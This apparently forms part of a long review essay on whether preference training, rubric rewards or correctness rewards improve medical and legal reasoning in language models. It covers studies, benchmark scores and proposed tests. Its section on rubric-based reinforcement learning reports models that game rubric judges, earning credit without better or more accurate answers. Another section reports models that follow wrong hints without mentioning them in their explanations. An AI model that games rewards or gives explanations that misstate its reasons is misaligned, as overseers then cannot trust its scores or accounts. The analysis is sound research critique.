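In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 medical tests into those that mainly need recall and those that need several steps of reasoning. Only 32.8% fell into the reasoning group, so a higher score on an ordinary medical test may involve little clinical reasoning. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, but sorting by word count alone agreed 72% of the time, so the reasoning label partly reflects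 a question's length.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The explanations for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% | 51.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.5% | 43.6% | 54.3% |
| SFT | 60.5% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| SFT with extra hard reasoning questions | 60.5% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
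| SFT, then reinforcement learning on those extra questions | 63.6% | 49.0% | 58.8% |

After SFT, reinforcement learning improved recall by 3.1 points and reasoning by 1.9, so these results don't support a neat division in which SFT teaches facts and reinforcement learning teaches reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone was the weakest of the training methods, particularly on reasoning questions. A general model seems to gain more when it is first trained on explanations.

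Thapa and colleagues also began each of the model's answers with a wrong guess, to see whether it would recover. This lowered accuracy by about a fifth, both for the model before reinforcement learning and for the model after it. Adding examples of recovery to the SFT data reduced the drop to about 5%.

### Whether gains carry over to other fields

No one can write an answer key for every specialty, so it would help if training in one field improved others. Cheng and colleagues tested this with GURU, a collection of about 92,000 checkable questions in mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and tables. They started with about 685,000 questions and removed duplicates and those that were too easy, apparently unsolvable or probably mislabeled. One sign of mislabeling was that a weak model did better on a question than a strong one.

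Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions from one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training questions came from other fields. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much only when the training questions came from the same field. The researchers suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any training brought out these skills, while the less familiar fields required learning something new.

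They inferred this exposure and did not measure it. Difficulty could explain part of the same pattern, because training in other fields also did little to improve scores on the hardest mathematics and programming tests. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that how often a model already succeeds at a task may matter more than the field.

Medicine and law were not among the six fields. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* found little sign that practice in mathematics helps a model in medicine, even though a great deal of medical text is online. This suggests that exposure to a field's text is not enough for such practice to help. After medical SFT, a version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, mainly in mathematics and code, scored 38.1%, while the ordinary base model scored 52.8%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the R1-trained model's score to 31.5%. The two starting models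 may have differed in other ways, but training in mathematical reasoning clearly did not give this one an advantage in medicine.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 14 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics or code gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests that included medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues also conclude that gains in one less structured field, such as law, transfer poorly to another, such as finance.

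The evidence for that last conclusion is thin. No model in the study had trained specifically on law, and only one, Fino1-8B, had trained on finance. Its score on PubMedQA fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, and its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, fell from 6.4% to 4.8%. PubMedQA has only three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. Scores this low suggest that the scoring program could not read most of the answers, and they are little evidence of what the model knows about medicine or law. Fino1-8B's score on the financial test also fell, by 3.8 points, so it had no improvement in finance that could transfer to other fields.

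Hu and colleagues trained their own model on 40,000 general reasoning questions, and it too got worse on the general tests. This doesn't show whether a real gain in legal reasoning would carry over to medicine. To find out, researchers would first have to produce such a gain, then test the model on medicine with answers in a format the scoring program can parse.

### Rubrics built from a patient's later record

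Many clinical decisions have no single right answer to check against. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, ran into this problem while building a system to draft notes for a public hospital. They first trained models on the hospital's own notes using SFT and DPO. The models reliably learned the drafting style but did poorly on the parts that needed reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result is close to what a hospital would see if the claim about RLHF were true.

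Their replacement uses records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital stays. They cut each stay in two at a random point, usually near the middle, and removed the diagnosis codes from the earlier part. A language model that could see both parts then wrote a question answerable from the earlier part alone, such as whether to change a drug's dose. It also wrote a reference answer, which at least one later event had to support.

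From these the language model wrote a rubric for that patient. Each criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or doesn't, worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

$$r=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points}}\right)$$

Criteria with negative points describe unsafe or unhelpful content, so meeting them lowers the score. During training, the model is given only the earlier record and the question. It writes several answers, and a judge scores them against the rubric. GRPO then reinforces those that score above the group average, just as it would if the scores came from an answer key.

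The specialist knowledge here comes from what the care team did next. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, to keep only stays where the care had apparently worked. But patients can recover despite a poor decision, and the model never trains on the stays that ended badly, where a different decision might have mattered most.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on new patients from 75.3% to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5 at 77.8%. Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained weights with the original ones to restore general abilities that reinforcement learning can damage, which raised the score to 84.9%. Merging took place after the training with rubrics and used no new medical data, but it accounted for about 7 of the 9.6 points gained.

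Another result raises doubts about what the score measures. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the reference answers, its score fell to 52.4%, even though the language model that wrote the rubrics had based them on those answers. The reference answers were short, and the rubrics gave points for many other things. The final model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, against 3,000 for GPT-5, and its biggest advantage was in completeness.

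Four physicians compared the final model's answers with those of other models without knowing which was which. Two orthopaedic surgeons read cases that mentioned the spine, and two family doctors read cases that mentioned obesity:

| CLR-voyance preferred to | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |

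The surgeons liked exhaustive answers, and one commented that "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and objected to long lists of tests that would waste resources. The two groups read different cases, so differences in preference may not fully explain the disagreement, but a model rewarded for matching one group's choices would clearly learn something different from a model rewarded for matching the other's. The physicians also found serious errors, including recommendations for new drugs that didn't account for what the patient already took, and aggressive treatment for heart attacks that the record did not support.

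The physicians approved of the rubrics themselves, judging 89% of the criteria relevant. They agreed less with the automatic judge about whether answers met them. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict as the physicians on 76.7% of criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported value is 0.42, which implies about 60% agreement by chance. The paper calls this value "substantial", but it is "moderate" on the scale the paper cites. Larger judges did no better. When GPT-5 judged whole answers, it preferred its own answers to CLR-voyance's every time.

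Other tests offer some independent support. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the final model scored 0.415, up from 0.364 for Qwen3-8B. On DDXPlus, which asks for a diagnosis, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.5%, a difference of only ten questions. The paper says that both model families improved on every test, but its table shows the smaller model's accuracy falling from 37.5% to 27.5% on DDXPlus.

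### Meeting a rubric without giving a better answer

A rubric can let style influence the reward again. Suppose a rubric for the chest X-ray gives a report 8 points for placing the band in the left lung, 3 for comparing the image with an earlier one, 3 for advice on follow-up and 2 for a clear summary. A terse report that only names the correct lung scores 8 out of 16. A polished report that wrongly places the band in the right lung but meets every other criterion also scores 8, so GRPO would favour neither. If the rubric also deducts 8 points for naming the wrong lung, the polished report scores zero.

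Real rubrics have few such penalties. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues analysed nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% depended on checking whether claims were true or on leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false statement it might make.

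They trained a Qwen model on medical questions with these rubrics, using a weak judge in one run and a strong one in another. Three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for a claim the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

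Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and relevance by 1.10.

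No physician took part in those comparisons, and language models may dislike long answers more than doctors do. On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training, although HealthBench also scores answers mostly on what they include. But differences in taste can't easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

Researchers have begun to propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. In the X-ray example, the simplest repair would be to add the penalty for the wrong lung, which someone would have to think of first.

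### Scores on expert-written tests in late 2026

*HealthBench Professional* tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, from advice about a patient's care to documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians write and agree on the rubric for each task. To discourage padding, the test subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A penalty like that would take about 18 points off CLR-voyance's average answer and about 3 off GPT-5's, enough to reverse the order of the two models on CLR-voyance's own test.

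The announcement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives length-adjusted scores for six models. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the other three entries below:

| Model or author | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
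| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians' own answers | 43.7 |

The leading models now score well above physicians on rubrics that physicians wrote. This is strong evidence that the models can write expert-level answers to the questions those rubrics cover, but weaker evidence that they would outperform physicians at the bedside, where a doctor also has to examine the patient and find out what is missing from the record.

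We also can't tell from the scores which training produced the skill. ChatGPT for Clinicians ran on GPT-5.4 but scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so a good part of a score can come from the instructions and tools around a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't say whether the rewards in that training came from people's choices, rubrics or answer keys.

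In OpenAI's announcement, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, calls the model a significant improvement on complex legal work and praises it for noticing unsupported assumptions. Noticing those is part of legal skill, but the announcement includes no score on a legal test, and a customer's impression is much closer to a preference than to a measurement.

### Whether a rubric counts as human feedback

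Training a model with reinforcement learning on a rubric written by physicians is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the sense that the rubric is the physicians' feedback on what the model should do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that RLHF and training with correctness rewards differ mainly in what the reward means, so the algorithm is no reason to reject the label. NVIDIA already uses the term RLHF for a stage whose score is an average over rubric items.

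The claim that RLHF doesn't teach specialised reasoning is too broad if RLHF means any training on human judgements, because a radiologist's rubric can reward a finding that a rater might overlook. But if RLHF means only training on which of two answers people prefer, gains from rubrics and answer keys can't refute the claim, because they come from a different kind of training.

The narrower meaning is more useful here because a rubric states the reason for a judgement, whereas the training algorithm has to infer it from a preference. Under the broadest meaning, even MedQA's answer key would count as human feedback, since examiners wrote it, and there would be hardly any other post-training to compare with RLHF. CLR-voyance is harder to classify under either meaning, because a language model wrote its rubrics from what doctors had done for each patient, and four other doctors checked a sample.

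## Tests that separate following instructions from understanding a field

Researchers can test whether training has improved a model's understanding of medicine or only its way of answering. They can change only one thing about a question and check whether the answer changes when it should. The table lists six such tests, with the results to expect from a model that has mainly learned to comply with requests and from one that understands the field.

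| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Compliance alone predicts | Understanding predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style crossed with correctness | Whether an answer is polished and, separately, whether it is right | The question and the evidence | The model prefers polished answers, right or wrong | The model prefers right answers, polished or plain |
| One decisive fact | A fact that determines the correct answer | Everything else in the question | The same answer to both versions | The correct answer to each version |
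| Rewording | Phrasing and irrelevant details | Every fact that matters | The answer sometimes changes | The answer stays the same |
| Replaced option | The correct option becomes "None of the other answers" | The question and the other options | A plausible wrong option | "None of the other answers" |
| Using a concept | The task, from defining the concept to applying it | The concept | Good definitions, poor applications | Good definitions and applications |
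| New facts | The facts that decide the case, which the question supplies | The kind of reasoning | A fluent answer based on familiar facts | An answer based on the new facts |

### Changing the style, one fact or the wording

To cross style with correctness, a researcher could write four versions of an X-ray report and ask a model to score each one against the image. Suppose it gave these scores out of 10:

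| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lung | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong lung | 4 | 7 |

On average, naming the correct lung adds 1.5 points and a polished style adds 2.5. The model distinguishes the correct lung from the wrong one, because it scores the correct report higher whenever the style is the same. But it scores the polished wrong report higher than the plain correct one. An ordinary preference pair would include only two of the four reports, so it couldn't separate the two effects.

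Adding a misleading hint to a question tests whether a model follows the prompt or relies on what it knows. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Without hints, the models got 86 to 92% right. When the prompt included a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", they chose the hinted option 74 to 85% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

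The models could answer most of these questions, so the experiment shows compliance overriding their medical knowledge. Following the hint can also be reasonable, since a student might believe an examiner who gives away an answer. A fairer test would attribute the hint to someone who could easily be mistaken, such as the patient.

To test whether a model responds correctly when one decisive fact changes, researchers can use the same kind of minimally edited pairs that FIRE-MPO uses for training. For example, nitrofurantoin is suitable for the MedQA patient who has a urinary infection at 22 weeks of pregnancy. If the question is edited to make her 39 weeks pregnant, the drug is no longer suitable, because close to delivery it can damage the baby's red blood cells. An expert needs to check each edit, since a careless edit can leave two defensible answers.

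The fairest way to score such a test is to give credit only when the model gets both versions right. On pairs of X-rays with the band on opposite sides, a model that always writes "left" gets half the images right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models kept the same answers when 150 MedQA questions were reworded. GPT-4o mini wrote three new versions of each question. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same for 49 to 90% of the new versions.

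Some of that variation occurs even without rewording. When the researchers asked a question ten times in the same words, the models gave their usual answer in 73 to 96% of runs. For four of the six models, that figure was only 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the question was reworded.

Some of the rewordings also lost facts. In the paper's example, the rewording replaced a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and the model changed its answer. The paper describes the clinical content as identical, but a cleft palate is a much more specific clue than "distinct facial features".

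### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the new versions, and the 68 in which that option was correct were kept. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step. A model that works out the answer for itself should choose the new option, since its answer is no longer listed.

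All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. The confidence limits also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74 instead of 68, so they may come from a different version of the test set.

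These slips matter little for the larger drops, but the evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. The model got six fewer questions right, and whether that is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction, because the researchers' McNemar test considers only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If DeepSeek-R1 lost six correct answers and gained none, the exact form of the test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it lost seven and gained one, the p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

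Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on pattern matching instead of reasoning. But students also do worse on such questions. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on pattern matching for most everyday reasoning about causes, because it suits those problems well.

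*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes another explanation, which is that models look for the best option on the list even when none is right. This is sensible on ordinary exam questions, which often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis.

Tam and colleagues' training experiment suggests that habit explains much of the drop. They used Llama 3 8B's own right and wrong answers to train it on general knowledge questions, some of which included "None of the above". The right answers served for SFT, and pairs of right and wrong answers for DPO:

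| Training | Ordinary questions | "None of the above" is correct | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| DPO | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

DPO doubled accuracy when "None of the above" was correct but hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The model seems to have become more likely to reject all the listed answers, sometimes wrongly, without learning much about the subjects. A developer who tested understanding by replacing correct answers with "None of the above" could therefore mistake the effect of a little preference training on the format for a large gain in medical reasoning.

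The weakness persists in newer models. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 mini got 94.4% of 1,259 MedQA questions right in the standard format, 72.4% when the correct option was replaced, and 90.1% when it was given no options. So on at least 17.7% of the questions (90.1 minus 72.4), it must have produced the correct answer unaided but failed to recognise that the answer was missing from the list. Other language models graded the unaided answers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a lack of medical facts can't explain most of the drop.

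When a test removes the answer options entirely, the result depends heavily on the questions and the grading. In *From Small to Large* (2026), removing them lowered the average score of twelve models from 82.3% to 50.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 34.7 points. Cocchieri and colleagues found that the similar Llama 3 8B did better on MedQA without options (72.2%) than with them (61.4%). They left out questions that don't make sense without options, and their automatic judge matched each answer to the closest option, which may have made the grading more generous.

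Cocchieri and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Med42, a medical version that had been through further instruction and preference tuning. These are averages over three sets of medical questions:

| Format | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med42 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| Correct option replaced | 30.1% | 29.4% |
| No options | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Choose the three wrong options | 31.2% | 47.5% |

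Med42 gained 16 points on the task of picking out the three wrong options and changed very little on the other task. Both tasks require much the same medical knowledge, so the gain looks like better compliance with an unusual instruction. This is some of the most direct evidence from a specialist field that preference training improves instruction following more than understanding, although the comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of other tuning.

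### Defining a concept and using it

A model that can define a contraindication should also be able to find one in a prescription. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for gaps between defining a concept and applying it, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for instance, can usually write one. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the same exam without being able to use the concepts it tests. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said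 that the word didn't rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples of those concepts, write new examples within given constraints, and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Their error rate on the recognition tasks was about 28%, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that random guessing scores 1.

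*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study had no human comparison group, and that students often memorise definitions they can't use. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues checked the tasks' difficulty only by presenting examples of mistakes they thought someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The reply also halves all three failure rates, but the paper had doubled only the recognition rate, so the 40% figures shouldn't be halved.

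Two of the tested models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, share a base model, but DeepSeek trained R1 much more heavily with correctness rewards. R1's failure rate was lower than V3's for recognition (0.47 against 0.57, both doubled), almost the same for writing (0.39 against 0.38) and higher for editing (0.52 against 0.36). But R1 was more consistent when asked whether its own examples fitted the concept. The comparison is weak evidence about any particular kind of reward, because the standard errors were between 0.05 and 0.09 and the models differed in more than one stage of post-training.

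More recent models still show such gaps, though not on every task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify a character's mental state and then use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one test, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour. On another, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 points. The researchers closed part of the gap by changing the prompts, so the models already had some of the skill they had failed to use.

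### Removing the reasons a model gives

Doctors also need to know whether a model's stated reasons influenced its answer. Bolla and colleagues asked each of their six models to answer a question and list five clinical concepts behind the answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases, although the paper's table of results by model gives an average of 25%.

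The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

The main objection to this measure is that several clues can each be enough. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical change on the electrocardiogram and a blood test showing damage to the heart muscle. A cardiologist would still suspect a heart attack if any one of these were missing. The cardiologist would score zero even though all three clues supported the diagnosis, so a low score on an easy question may reflect competence.

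The results fit this explanation. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the six models, changed its answer after 3.5% of removals on easy questions, which most of the models usually got right, and 38.2% on hard ones. About two-thirds of the questions were easy.

Random variation could also produce the paradox. When a model is unsure, it is more likely to be wrong, and its answer may change no matter what the researchers remove. The paper reports higher scores where the model's answers varied more between identical runs, as this explanation predicts. Its worked example also counts DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as reasons whose removal changed the answer, but the case as printed mentions neither. Unless the full question mentioned them, the researchers had nothing to remove, and the answer changed for some other reason.

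Asking the unchanged question again would show how much of the effect is random. Removing clues in combination would work for the heart attack example, because the answer should change once all three are gone. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't using the case at all. Five concepts can be removed in 31 combinations, so a full test would take about six times as many queries as removing each one separately.

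Afolabi and colleagues found an even lower rate. Removing a reasoning step changed their three leading models' answers about 10% of the time, though they acknowledge that removing one step at a time sets only a lower limit. They also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but average accuracy fell for all three models. The discrepancy arises because they compared the rate of improvement among the 8 to 14 questions each model had originally got wrong with the rate of harm among the 86 to 92 it had got right.

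Another test checks the reasons models give for their answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked models to explain each option in Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. In 38% of its correct answers, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong reason for rejecting at least one other option. The figure was 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 15% for MedGemma-27B, its medical version, so medical training made no clear difference. The automatic judge sometimes misread negative statements, which inflated all these rates. Physicians would be better judges, but even a sound explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

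### Cases with new facts

Published exam questions can't show how a model handles unfamiliar cases. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and gave GPT-5 mini only the four options, it chose the right one 44.1% of the time on MedQA, compared with 25% for guessing. They prompted the model to recall the answer from its training. The model may have memorised some questions and used clues in the options to answer others.

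A test that supplies facts no model could have seen would be better than one that changes the names and numbers in an old case in which the same fact still decides the answer. For example, a lawyer could invent a statute under which a tenant may end a lease within 20 days of a flood, unless the landlord has offered a home of at least the same size. The question might describe a tenant who gave notice on day 18, after turning down the landlord's offer of a smaller flat. A competent lawyer who had never seen the statute before would conclude from it that the notice was valid. A model that relies on familiar rules might answer from real tenancy law instead.

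The question supplies the statute, so a wrong answer can't be due to a missing fact. The test therefore isolates reasoning, but it doesn't measure what a lawyer has to know without being told. A second version could measure that knowledge separately by asking about real rules without quoting them.

### An experiment with checkpoints

Running these tests only on finished models can't show what RLHF contributed, because those models have usually been through several kinds of training. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, possibly because they were trained with rewards for correct answers. But they also had different base models from the others and were built to reason for longer. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's exam scores before and after that training comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF, but it used ordinary exam questions.

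The missing experiment would use an open model for which researchers have the base checkpoint and full control of later training:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a general set of example answers, and save the SFT checkpoint.
2. Train three copies of that checkpoint on the same medical questions. One learns from doctors' choices between pairs of its own answers, one from correctness rewards, and one from more SFT on reference answers.
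3. Give each copy the same amount of computing and try the same number of training settings.
4. Develop a good prompt for every checkpoint, including the base model, with equal effort and on separate questions.
5. Test all five checkpoints on new questions, each with a reworded version and a version in which one decisive fact is different.
6. Have specialists grade the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

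The extra SFT copy is there to rule out the possibility that additional training alone caused the gain. The clinical study by Savage and colleagues could not rule this out. The prompts matter because a base model needs a few sample questions and answers to follow the expected format.

Specialists could recognise the preference-trained copy by its style, even without seeing the checkpoints' names. To prevent this, an assistant could reduce each answer to its decisions, such as the diagnosis, drug, dose and follow-up, before the specialists grade it for correctness. Other graders could assess the full answers for tone, format and compliance.

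Methods that use the same amount of computing can differ in cost, so the researchers should also report the hours of expert work that went into each copy. A hospital could then decide which method was worth paying for.

If the claim about RLHF is right, the preference-trained copy will score higher than the SFT checkpoint on tone and format, but no higher on pairs that differ in one decisive fact. The copy trained with correctness rewards will improve on those pairs. If the preference-trained copy also improves on them, and by more than the copy with extra SFT, the claim is wrong for that model and that data. Sampling the SFT checkpoint many times on each question (pass@k) would then show whether the gains came mostly from answers the checkpoint could already produce.

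If the preference-trained copy fails, the doctors may have missed the errors, or the training may have failed to pass on what they noticed. To find out which, the researchers could train another copy on pairs in which the answer key instead of a doctor determines the preferred answer. If that copy improved and the first didn't, the doctors' choices would be the cause.

### How many questions the experiment would need

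Small differences between checkpoints are easy to mistake for real ones. Suppose one checkpoint gets 60% of 400 questions right and another gets 62%. If each had answered its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{400}+\frac{0.62\times0.38}{400}}\approx 0.034$$

or about 3.4 percentage points. The 2-point difference is only about 0.6 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

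The estimate becomes more precise if both checkpoints answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others and this affects both scores in the same way. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the second checkpoint gets right, $c$ the number that only the first gets right, and $n$ the total. The standard error is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

On 400 questions, if the second checkpoint scores 62% and the first 60%, they answer 248 and 240 correctly. If 24 of those questions are answered correctly by the second checkpoint alone and 16 by the first alone, the two have the same result on the other 360. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 1.6 points, less than half the earlier figure, with no extra questions. But the two-point difference is still only 1.3 standard errors, not enough to rule out chance.

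The researchers would need about 9,300 questions per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, if each checkpoint answered a different set. They would need about 2,000 if both checkpoints answered the same questions and their results differed on 10% of them. Different versions of one case should count as one question, because a model that misunderstands the original will probably get the variants wrong too.

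Even with a larger test, if the researchers train each copy only once, a difference between copies may come from the random order of the examples or from which answers the model happened to write during training. They would need to repeat each kind of training several times and check that the differences between methods are larger than those between repeats of the same method.

The questions also need to be hard enough to separate the checkpoints. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) compared GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Their scores ranged from 95.6% to 97.2%, a difference of about 13 questions, and no two models differed significantly. On Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* (2026), less than one percentage point separated the top ten models in April. Researchers can't use a question that every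 checkpoint gets right to compare training methods, so they should run a separate pilot test to find questions that the SFT checkpoint gets right only some of the time.
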